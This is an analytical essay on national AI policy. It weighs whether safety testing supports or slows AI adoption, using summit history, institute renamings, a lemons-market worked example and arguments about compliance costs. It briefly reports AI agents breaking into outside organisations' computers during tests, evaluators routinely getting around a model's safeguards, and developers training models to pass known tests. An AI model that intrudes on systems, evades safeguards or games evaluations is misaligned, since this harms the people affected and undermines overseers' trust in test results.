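# AI safety and AI adoption in national policy: can testing and trust serve both?

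## How safety and adoption came to be set against each other

Most governments with an AI policy want to promote AI adoption, which means getting businesses, public bodies and individuals to use AI for more than trivial tasks. They expect this to bring economic growth and better public services. They also want AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from misuse, from system failures or from people losing control of a system. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether one aim helps or hinders the other.

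The disagreement becomes practical when a government has to decide whether to require testing. Suppose a minister is considering a law that would bar companies from selling a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, until someone had tested whether it could help an attacker and how well its safeguards held. The minister also has a target for the share of firms using AI. Testing takes time and money, so some products would reach customers later. But a cautious bank may finally buy once it can read results from someone other than the seller. Or the tests may make little difference to the bank because it lacks staff who know how to use the product. The minister needs to know which of these effects is the largest.

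### The basic terms

People use several of the terms in this debate loosely. Suppose, for example, that a hospital is considering buying an AI system that summarises patients' notes. The company that built the system is the developer. The hospital would be the deployer, because it would put the system to use. A company that runs its own model in its own product is both.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how it behaves. The developer might run the system on a thousand old records and count how often the summary leaves out an allergy. The hospital can't use that count unless the developer shares it. Assurance is the wider work of measuring a system's trustworthiness and communicating the result to those who rely on it. An audit examines a system or company against stated criteria, and can be done by the company's own staff or by outsiders. In certification,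 a certifying body formally states that a product, process or company meets a standard. A certificate's usefulness to the hospital depends on the standard behind it. For example, a certificate for the developer's management process does not show how often the system leaves out allergies.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government advisory body, sets out what happens when people trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. A hospital that relies on an AI summariser that omits allergies runs a risk it does not know about, while one that turns down a summariser that works well loses the benefit of a good tool. CDEI wanted "justified trust", where people rely on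 systems that deserve it, and saw two obstacles: finding out reliably whether a system is trustworthy, and explaining the finding to people who cannot check it themselves.

CDEI borrowed the structure of assurance from accounting. A responsible party (here the developer) makes a claim, a practitioner examines it, and a user (here the hospital) relies on the conclusion. The practitioner needs a subject that people can measure consistently, suitable criteria and enough relevant evidence. A third-party evaluator, which is neither the developer nor the deployer, best fits the practitioner's role. Some subjects are better suited to this kind of examination than others, and CDEI's techniques range from formal verification to impact assessments. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system satisfies a requirement, but it fails when the requirement is ambiguous. Impact assessments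 rely on expert judgement about harms that nobody can yet observe. Many of the harms that worry governments are uncertain in this way, so the minister should not expect a guarantee from any test.

The difference between trust and trustworthiness matters for the minister's decision too. People decide whether to use a system based on how much they trust it, but whether it harms them depends on the system itself. A reassuring label could raise trust, and therefore adoption, without making the system any safer. An honest test could lower trust, which is the right result if the system is bad, though a minister with an adoption target would not welcome it.

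### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Governments at first treated safety and adoption as compatible. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said the developers of such models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included safety testing and evaluations. They gave adoption less emphasis, but they wanted to foster public trust so that AI could realise its full potential, and they recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

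Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the summit, to give their governments the technical means to evaluate new models. British ministers later told Parliament that Britain's institute was the first in the world.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the balance was more even. Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They did not explain how safety and innovation were related, so the phrase could mean that the goals support each other or that they compete.

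Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, gave an explanation that November in San Francisco, at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The network's members, from nine countries and the European Commission, planned to develop common testing practices, run joint tests and agree on how to interpret the results. TIME quoted Raimondo as saying, "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation."

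This causal chain holds only if every step does, and a case from the same week casts doubt on the first. The American and British institutes shared preliminary findings from their evaluation of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They found that users could "routinely" get around the safeguards against harmful requests, and added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems. A hospital that read this would have had reason to trust the model's safeguards less. The finding was still useful to buyers and the developer because it was true, but it seems unlikely to have sped up a sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless told the meeting that testing of advanced systems should be mandatory, while warning that governments must be "really careful about how we do it".

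### Paris

The emphasis changed at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. France had named it the AI Action Summit, and Laura Caroli explained in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that "action" in practice meant adoption. The French invited more than 1,000 people, including investors and company heads, whereas the British had capped their summit at 100. The French also announced €109 billion of investment in France.

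President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day with a speech, published on the French government's public information site as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He complained that Europe is "most of the time too slow" and proposed simplifying its rules and following the example of Notre-Dame, the Paris cathedral that France had rebuilt to a fixed deadline after a fire. Officials would set a timeline, streamline the procedures and put somebody in charge. Macron promised this approach for data centres and for the authorisations that products need before going to market, the stage at which a pre-release test would take place.

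JD Vance, the American vice-president, went further the next morning. In *Remarks* (2025) to the summit, he said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said compliance was expensive, and claimed that some small firms had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He also argued that established companies may ask for safety rules because the rules keep out competitors, and that progress depends more on power plants and chip factories than on "hand-wringing about safety". He did add that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

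The speech offers little evidence about testing, though its arguments deserve consideration. The European laws that Vance criticised govern personal data and online content. They may show what compliance can cost a small firm, but neither requires testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Vance did not estimate the delay such a requirement would cause.

Macron answered within hours. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit, according to the Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron*. He had promised on Monday to clear away procedures, but on Tuesday he defended rules as a condition of progress. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY* lists building trust as one of three messages Macron drew from the summit, along with rapid acceleration and international governance.

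The final statement also repeated the older argument. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, about sixty countries and regional bodies agreed that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign, but the reasons that CSIS gathered suggest that they objected to other things. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

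Observers at the time still saw a turn away from safety. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab titled its analysis *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Caroli thought safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is a slight overstatement, given the sentence on trust and safety and the signatories' praise for Bletchley and Seoul. But discussion of loss of control had moved to the side events, and companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul used the main stage to show new products.

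### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris summit, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

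The British government presented this as reducing risks to support growth, rather than as choosing growth over safety. It titled its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The version that the trade association ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established* includes a promise that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". In Munich, Kyle listed the jobs and savings that AI would bring, then told the audience that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks. This reasoning is close to Raimondo's, but with the emphasis on national security and crime.

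The United States justified its renaming differently. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But he also expected the centre to evaluate new AI systems' capabilities and look for vulnerabilities in them.

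Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the testers. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (2025), Evi Fuelle and Courtney Lang, fellows at the Atlantic Council, describe the two renamings as part of a wider shift in which governments turned from existential risk and societal harm to investment, national adoption plans and proposals to slow or prevent new regulation. The change in priorities was real but narrower than the speeches suggest, because both governments still saw a need to know what the most capable models can do.

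### The break-ins of summer 2026 and the response

Safety returned to the centre of policy after the summer of 2026, when several leading companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests. The break-ins made it harder to put safety off until AI was widely used. In November California sued OpenAI over one of them, alleging inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, as well as the beneficial use of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

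### The views in dispute

Raimondo's chain is the shortest statement of the view that credible testing serves both safety and adoption. Fuelle and Lang defend a version in which testing is a means to adoption. Vance's speech contains most of the opposing view, which is that requirements take time and money, that small firms struggle to meet them, and that people get useful products later or never. The two camps also draw different lessons from businesses' desire for legal certainty, which means knowing which rules apply to a use of AI, what they require and who is liable. Testing rules could provide that certainty if they are clear, or destroy it if they are vague or keep changing.

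Other critics doubt that trust has much effect on adoption. Firms may not be using AI because they lack skills or good data, or have found no profitable use for it. Some also object to treating safety as a means to adoption. Preventing serious harm is worthwhile even if it does not increase adoption, and a campaign to make people trust AI may lead them to rely on systems that do not deserve that trust.

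Much of this disagreement is about facts. If distrust keeps people from using AI, it should be visible in their behavior as well as in their poll answers. If tests, labels and certificates work as Raimondo's chain requires, buyers should notice them and act differently. Researchers can also measure how much safety requirements cost and who pays, at least in markets that already have them.

Buyers and the public may not need the same tests. The hospital wants to know whether the summaries are accurate on its own wards, and it has to allow for an evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests and in real use. The minister wants to know whether the underlying model could help someone attack the hospital. Even if one testing programme could answer both questions, the minister would still have to decide whether to make it compulsory and whether the developer, a government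 institute or a private third-party evaluator should run it.

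## The case that testing builds the trust adoption needs

People who believe that testing serves both safety and adoption often state the conclusion without the reasoning. Step by step, their argument is roughly this:

1. AI products differ in quality, and buyers cannot see the differences before they buy.
2. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones hold back, or offer only what an average product would be worth to them.
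3. Credible tests reveal which products are good.
4. Buyers believe the results and act on them, so use rises.
5. Developers then have a reason to build products that pass, which makes AI safer.

Gina Raimondo argued that safety leads to trust and trust leads to adoption, but she left out the buyer's ignorance, which the argument here mainly depends on. If the hospital's staff try the note summariser for a month, they will notice a fault that occurs every day, but rare faults are harder to find. If they check 300 summaries and find no missing allergies, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year could still have nearly 1,000 bad ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, staff would have to check about 30,000 summaries without finding an error. A third-party evaluator could do that work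 once and share the result with every hospital, although each hospital would still have to allow for the evaluation gap.

### The argument in policy documents

Fuelle and Lang wrote in July 2025 that companies "crave certainty" and that adoption depends on trust. They concluded that if adoption is the objective, "AI testing, evaluations, and governance are the methods".

Fuelle and Lang asked governments to check whether existing rules cover AI agents, promote industry-led discussion of open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), encourage internationally recognised tests, and work with companies across borders so that national approaches fit together. They acknowledged that developers report test results inconsistently and that good test data is hard to find. They also warned against overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on anything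 new. Their argument therefore relies on tests that governments and companies still have to build.

Part of the certainty businesses want is also legal. Fuelle and Lang's examples include American companies that feared a patchwork of state rules and 44 European chief executives who asked the European Union to delay its AI Act. A better product test would not resolve either complaint, because legal certainty comes from legislators and regulators. They can, however, provide certainty about both the product and the law by accepting a particular test as proof that a company has met its obligations. Fuelle and Lang give no data on how many firms hold back because of either kind of uncertainty.

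British MPs reached a similar conclusion. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into AI adoption and safety by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day. Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its members, who came from three parties, wrote that Britain must spread AI through its economy and society to get the most from it, and that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted".

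The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. There is no definition of acceptable harms or of risk thresholds.
2. The government has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, on containment and on developers' internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
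6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress, and the rules on liability fall short.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Its main recommendations combine five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm, and an international convention on AI safety. The committee also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how all the relevant laws fit together, because it expects this to raise public trust and so speed up adoption. It praised the AI Security Institute but noted that the institute depends on companies' cooperation. A company can decline to hand over a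 model before release, or carry on when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own.

Only a few of the ten gaps concern information that a hospital could use to choose a product. Independent verification would help, as would pre-release evidence and incident reports if the hospital could read them. A power to halt deployment would not help the hospital choose between summarisers, but it might prevent an accident that would put hospitals off all of them. The committee plainly had this in mind, since it wrote that the recent break-ins by AI agents had damaged trust. Such an accident also harms developers who had no part in it. Because the developer responsible bears only some of the harm, each developer has less reason to test than the industry as a whole would like.

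The committee cited estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and put the gain at up to £38 billion of extra output annually. But it cited no source for its claim that these benefits depend on trust. The committee also hopes that Britain will sell AI assurance abroad. Britain could benefit from those sales even if its own firms ignored test results, provided foreign customers paid for them.

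In the United States, successive administrations have made this argument. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on "earned trust". One part, *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), described how outsiders could verify developers' claims.

The Trump administration's version of the argument is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose introduction quotes JD Vance's Paris speech on the harm that regulation could do. The plan describes the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of AI models. It says sectors such as healthcare lag behind because people distrust the technology or do not understand it, the regulations are complex, and there are no clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. Blaming both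 too many rules and too few standards is consistent if the state enforces the rules and companies choose whether to use the standards. The White House wanted fewer enforced rules and more voluntary standards.

The plan's section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" treats testing as a way to measure AI's reliability and performance in regulated industries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, would publish guidelines so that other agencies could run their own evaluations, and support research into how to measure AI systems. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would bring agencies and researchers together to share what they had learned.

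Other measures in the plan would help buyers more directly. NIST would work on standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and would measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. A hospital wants to know about productivity as well as safety, because a safe summariser may still save no time. Regulators would also set up sandboxes, in which companies try out AI tools under supervision. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, the companies would commit to sharing their data and results. This would let other firms learn from the trials.

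Some readers linked the evaluations to trust more explicitly than the White House did. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), told clients that the support for evaluations was meant to give deployers greater confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, discussed the evaluations under the heading "Building Trust". The support for evaluations would not require developers to test anything.

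The White House put evaluations of national security risks in a separate part of the plan, on diplomacy and security. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI placed them first among the plan's promising ideas. The plan therefore separates the minister's concern about attacks from the hospital's concern about reliability.

### The market for lemons

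The economic theory behind the argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*. His main example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The owner of a car has learned from using it how good it is, but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which reflects the average car. This is too little for the owners of the best cars, so they keep them. That lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

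Akerlof gave a simple version in which trade stops altogether. The quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 1/2. A buyer values such a car at 3/4, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the average quality falls with it. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer values it at 3*p*/4, so nobody buys. Above 2 every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

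Dishonest sellers therefore harm more than the buyers they cheat, because they also drive honest sellers out of business. Akerlof pointed to institutions that counteract this, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. These exist for AI too, so a hospital can demand a guarantee or buy from a company with a reputation to lose. Testing has to add to the protection buyers already have.

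Akerlof's theory fits AI imperfectly. His car owner knows whether the car is a lemon, but a developer may not know how a model will behave. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that even a model's creators often cannot explain a particular output. An extra copy of an AI product is also cheap to supply, so a low price need not drive a good developer out of the market. Developers seem more likely to skip the expensive work of making a product reliable enough for a hospital, because the hospital could not recognise the improvement and so would not pay for it.

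### A worked example

An example shows how a test could repair such a market and how good the test has to be. Suppose sellers have 100 AI products, each of which could go to one buyer, and half are reliable. A reliable product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply. An unreliable one is worth 20 and costs 10. Only the sellers know which products are reliable. Buyers compete, so they bid the price up to what a product is worth on average.

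With all 100 products on sale, the average value to buyers is (100 + 20) / 2 = 60. Sellers of reliable products cannot cover their cost of 70 at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only the 50 unreliable products remain, and these sell for 20 each.

Now introduce a test that 90% of reliable products pass, along with 20% of unreliable ones. A seller whose product passes pays a fee of 5. Out of the 100 products, 45 reliable and 10 unreliable ones pass, so the average value of a product that has passed is

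(45 × 100 + 10 × 20) / 55 ≈ 85.

Reliable sellers now need 75 to cover their costs and the fee. They can get about 85, so they return. The five reliable products that failed stay off the market, because nobody will pay 70 for a product that failed. The 40 unreliable products that failed still sell for 20, unless the government bars them.

| | Reliable products in use | Unreliable products in use | Total in use | Net gain |
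|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Test; sellers may still sell products that fail | 45 | 50 | 95 | 1,575 |
| Test; government bars products that fail | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1,175 |
| Buyers can see quality for themselves | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,000 |

The net gain is what the products are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of supplying them and the fees.

The test nearly doubles adoption, from 50 to 95, and triples the net gain. This would be an excellent result if the minister's only target were adoption. But 50 unreliable products are still in use, as many as before, and ten of their buyers have paid 85 for something worth 20. Barring products that fail does more for safety. In the table, it cuts the number of unreliable products in use from 50 to 10, and adoption is still slightly higher than with no test. The bar also removes 40 products that were each worth 10 more to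 their buyers than they cost, so it is worthwhile if each would have done more than 10 of harm to other people.

The result depends on how well the test separates good products from bad ones. Write *q* for the share of unreliable products that pass. Reliable sellers stay only if a product that has passed is worth at least 75:

(0.9 × 100 + *q* × 20) / (0.9 + *q*) ≥ 75, which gives *q* ≤ 0.41.

If more than about 41% of unreliable products pass, reliable sellers leave and the market fails again. In other words, a reliable product has to be at least 2.2 times as likely to pass as an unreliable one. Selective reporting can push a test below this threshold even if its questions stay the same. Suppose sellers may take the original test three times and report only their best result. If each attempt is independent, 49% of unreliable products will pass at least once, along with nearly all the reliable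 ones. A pass is then worth about 74, slightly too little to keep reliable sellers in the market. This is one reason to care about the inconsistent reporting that worried Fuelle and Lang.

Buyers' beliefs about the test matter as much as its accuracy. If they wrongly think that half of all unreliable products pass, they will offer only 71, and the reliable sellers will leave even though the test is good. If instead 80% of unreliable products pass but buyers still think the figure is 20%, they will go on paying 85 for products that are worth 62 on average. Until they find out, adoption will be as high as it was with the good test, so a minister who looked only at adoption figures could not tell the bad test from the good one.

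The example also weakens the claim that testing gives developers a reason to build safer products. With the original test, a reliable seller passes nine times in ten and makes a profit of about 10 on each sale, or about 9 on average. An unreliable seller makes 10 when it fails and about 70 when it passes, which happens one time in five. Its average profit is about 22, so a developer that could choose would build the unreliable product. Reliability is more profitable only if fewer than about 9% of unreliable products pass, a much stricter condition than the 41% needed to bring reliable sellers back. The exact figures depend on the invented costs, but the problem is general. When reliability is expensive, a fairly good test can restore the market for reliable products and still reward developers who cut corners.

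Not every market needs a test, either. If more than 62.5% of the products had been reliable from the start, buyers would have offered at least 70 and no reliable seller would have left. The case for testing is weaker where most products are already good, or where buyers can already identify the good ones by their brands and guarantees.

### How approval can change what buyers believe

In the example, each product's quality is already fixed and the test only detects it. In the chapter *Confidence Games* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued more broadly that regulation helps to create markets by giving people grounds for confidence in what they buy. The chapter defined approval regulation as a system in which a transaction needs the state's permission, and the state decides only after a process in which the producer may test the product. Carpenter's main example is the approval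 of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterpart. The minister's testing law would also be approval regulation if models had to pass the tests.

*Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) presents a formal model of the idea. A firm can sell a product only after a regulator approves it based on experiments. The experiments are observable, unbiased (right on average) and non-anticipable (nobody can foresee the results). The firm and the regulator disagree only about how good a product has to be.

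From these assumptions they showed that the disagreement leads the firm to provide more information than it would without regulation. Users are then more certain about the quality of the products on sale, so they consume more of the better ones and switch to them more readily. The result holds even for risk-neutral users, who care only about how a product performs on average. It also holds when approval makes the products little or no safer, because the benefit comes from what users learn.

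Information alone can increase the use of a new product. For example, a hospital might have an established product that it values at 70. A new product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, an average of 60, so the hospital stays with the old one. If the regulator's experiments reveal the new product's value, the hospital will switch in the half of cases where it is worth 100. The hospital then gets 85 on average instead of 70, even though neither product has improved.

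Testing can also reduce adoption. If the hospital valued its established product at only 50, it would adopt the new one without any test. The experiments would then lead it to reject the new product half the time. The hospital would still be better off, with an average of 75 instead of 60, but fewer hospitals would use the new product. So honest testing raises adoption where buyers are too wary and lowers it where they are too keen. A government that expects testing to increase the use of AI is assuming that most potential users are too wary. Carpenter and colleagues were suitably cautious, and wrote only that restrictions on market entry "may be associated with" greater use.

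That still challenged economists who regard entry restrictions simply as a way of reducing supply. Carpenter and colleagues also complained that the usual cost-benefit analyses ignore the effect on confidence. The minister's officials would make the same mistake if they counted the months of delay that a testing law would cause but left out any buyers it reassured. Leaving out the delay would be just as bad. The model's prediction that use may rise is no evidence that AI use would rise.

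### Whether AI testing meets the conditions

The model's assumptions are a useful checklist for AI testing. One is that experiments are observable, yet some of the most important findings about frontier models stay partly secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, raised this with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. In the exchange, published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies. Experts inside the companies would see more than any outsider, but a hospital would learn only what they were free to publish, and there can be good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker.

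Tests also have to be unbiased. NTIA accepted that developers' own assessments are useful and that outside evaluators can build on them, but thought the riskiest systems may also need independent evaluation. CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up* extends the concern to government agencies, which it says pursue their own interests just as companies do, and proposes that bodies such as university departments help write the tests. One of its examples is a test of how well AI models analyse and write intelligence reports, which it expects would improve the models and make their users more confident in the results. A test this close to a buyer's own work probably has the best chance of predicting how a model will perform for that buyer, but it costs more per buyer because a hospital and an intelligence agency would need different tests.

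A developer that knows what a test contains can train a model to pass it, and the result is then no longer hard to predict. In the worked example, this would raise the share of unreliable products that pass, and the benefit disappears if that share reaches 41%. Common standards make this problem worse because developers have more reason to prepare for a test that every buyer uses. But common standards also make it easier for buyers to compare products, which is presumably why a House of Lords committee called for "common auditing methods" to support business adoption, as techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* recounts.

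The argument for testing is therefore sound if the tests separate good products from bad ones well enough and buyers believe the results. Theory can't show that either condition holds for AI. The pass rates in the example are invented, and real evaluations of AI products may separate good from bad less well. Whether buyers would respond to accurate results is also an empirical question, on which research into seals and certificates in other markets offers some evidence.

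## The case that safety requirements slow adoption

The worked example makes assumptions that favour testing. The fee was 5 per sale whatever the seller's size, the test took no time, no developer refused to take it, and everybody knew the rules in advance. People who think that safety requirements slow adoption doubt that real requirements would meet these conditions.

### Fixed costs and small firms

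Much of the cost of meeting a requirement is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand. A lawyer has to read the law, an engineer has to write the documentation, and somebody has to run the test. Suppose the test in the worked example costs a flat 15,000 per product instead of 5 per sale. Reliable sellers could charge about 85 for something that cost them 70, which left about 15 per sale to pay for testing. A developer therefore needs about 1,000 customers to break even. One with 10,000 customers pays 1.5 per customer, which it can easily cover. One with 500 would have to pay 30 per customer, twice what it can afford, so it gives up on the product.

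Buyers with unusual needs lose the most from required safety tests. A summariser for general wards would have enough customers to pay for the test, but one designed for burns units might not, so those units would go without it even if it worked very well.

Start-ups have made this complaint about the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. In the summer of 2025, the heads of more than 30 start-ups called it a "rushed ticking time bomb", according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). They feared that it would give better-funded American companies an advantage. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws included a similar argument, that the variety of state rules makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The R Street Institute,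 a think tank, quotes the passage in *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*.

Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Few start-ups train models that large. But such an exemption does not help small companies that deploy AI if the law also regulates its use. SiliconANGLE reported that many European executives feared that simply using a large language model would subject them to the same rules as the biggest technology companies.

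### Delay before release

If a law requires tests before release, customers must wait until the tests are finished. Suppose the summariser would save each of 100 hospitals 1,000 hours of staff time a month. During a three-month test, they would lose 300,000 hours. Nobody records these lost hours, whereas a missed allergy may lead to an inquiry, so officials may well give the allergy too much weight relative to the hours. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours a single light federal rulebook, warns that without such a rulebook more Americans will be unable to use tools that millions already rely on to answer health questions and to learn.

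A constant delay may still have little effect on the number of users. If every model is released three months late, hospitals always have the best model from three months ago, and most will probably still use it. They miss the improvements developers made in those three months, which are large when models are improving quickly. A rule that required a new test for every update would do more damage. Developers would save up their changes and release them together, which would delay a correction for missed allergies until the next release.

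One alternative is to test products after release. Hodan Omaar (2025) of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, told the White House that rapid adoption should be the "cornerstone" of its AI policy. Omaar proposed that agencies remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and that the government's AI testers develop evaluations for systems already in use and set up national databases of AI incidents. Omaar cited Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose insurer used an AI model to decide how long to pay for nursing care after a fall, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. Omaar thought such systems should be fixed, because abandoning AI would preserve the waste in American healthcare, where nearly a third of spending goes on administration.

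Testing after release is reasonable for faults that people can find and repair. However, if the allegation is true, Lokken was harmed before anyone found the fault. Testing after release also comes too late to prevent irreversible harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design.

### Developers that stay away

A developer may also decide not to sell in a country with strict requirements. It will weigh the profit it expects there against the burden of complying, which includes any delay, any secrets it has to reveal and the chance that other countries will copy the law. A smaller market brings less profit, but much of the burden stays the same, so a requirement that a developer would accept in the United States might drive it out of a smaller country.

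Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued on the BBC on 6 December 2026 against both a law to slow frontier AI and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said the difficulty would be if Britain took a legal step and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said frontier models come first from the United States and, after a delay, from China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). A British law could therefore keep the models out of Britain without changing how anyone builds them. Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

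The loss could affect much of the economy. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services instead of building models themselves. The hospital's summariser might come from a British company but run on an American model. If the American developer withdrew, the hospital would lose the summariser.

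Safety could suffer as well. Reynolds argued that Britain might lose the technology it needs to defend itself against AI risks. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. In that case, a law that required testing could reduce the amount of testing the institute is able to do.

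Other politicians and executives have given similar warnings about the EU. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned in 2023 that the AI Act could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw their capital. Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* reports that Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, called the rules "confusing" and warned that they could limit which AI products reach the market.

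Reynolds described a possibility without saying how likely it was, and it seems much more likely under some laws than others. A law that forced developers to slow down would burden them heavily. A duty to hand over models for testing would burden them less, because American developers already give the British institute early access voluntarily. They might object more strongly if the law let the government block a release or delay it for months. Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is legally true, but how much Parliament can demand depends on how much developers want British customers.

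Reynolds's argument is also mainly about Britain acting alone. According to Business Quarter, the day before the interview Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, comparing this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. If many countries accepted the same test, perhaps under the agreement Burnham has proposed, a developer could take it once, and could avoid it only by giving up all those markets.

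### Different rules in different places

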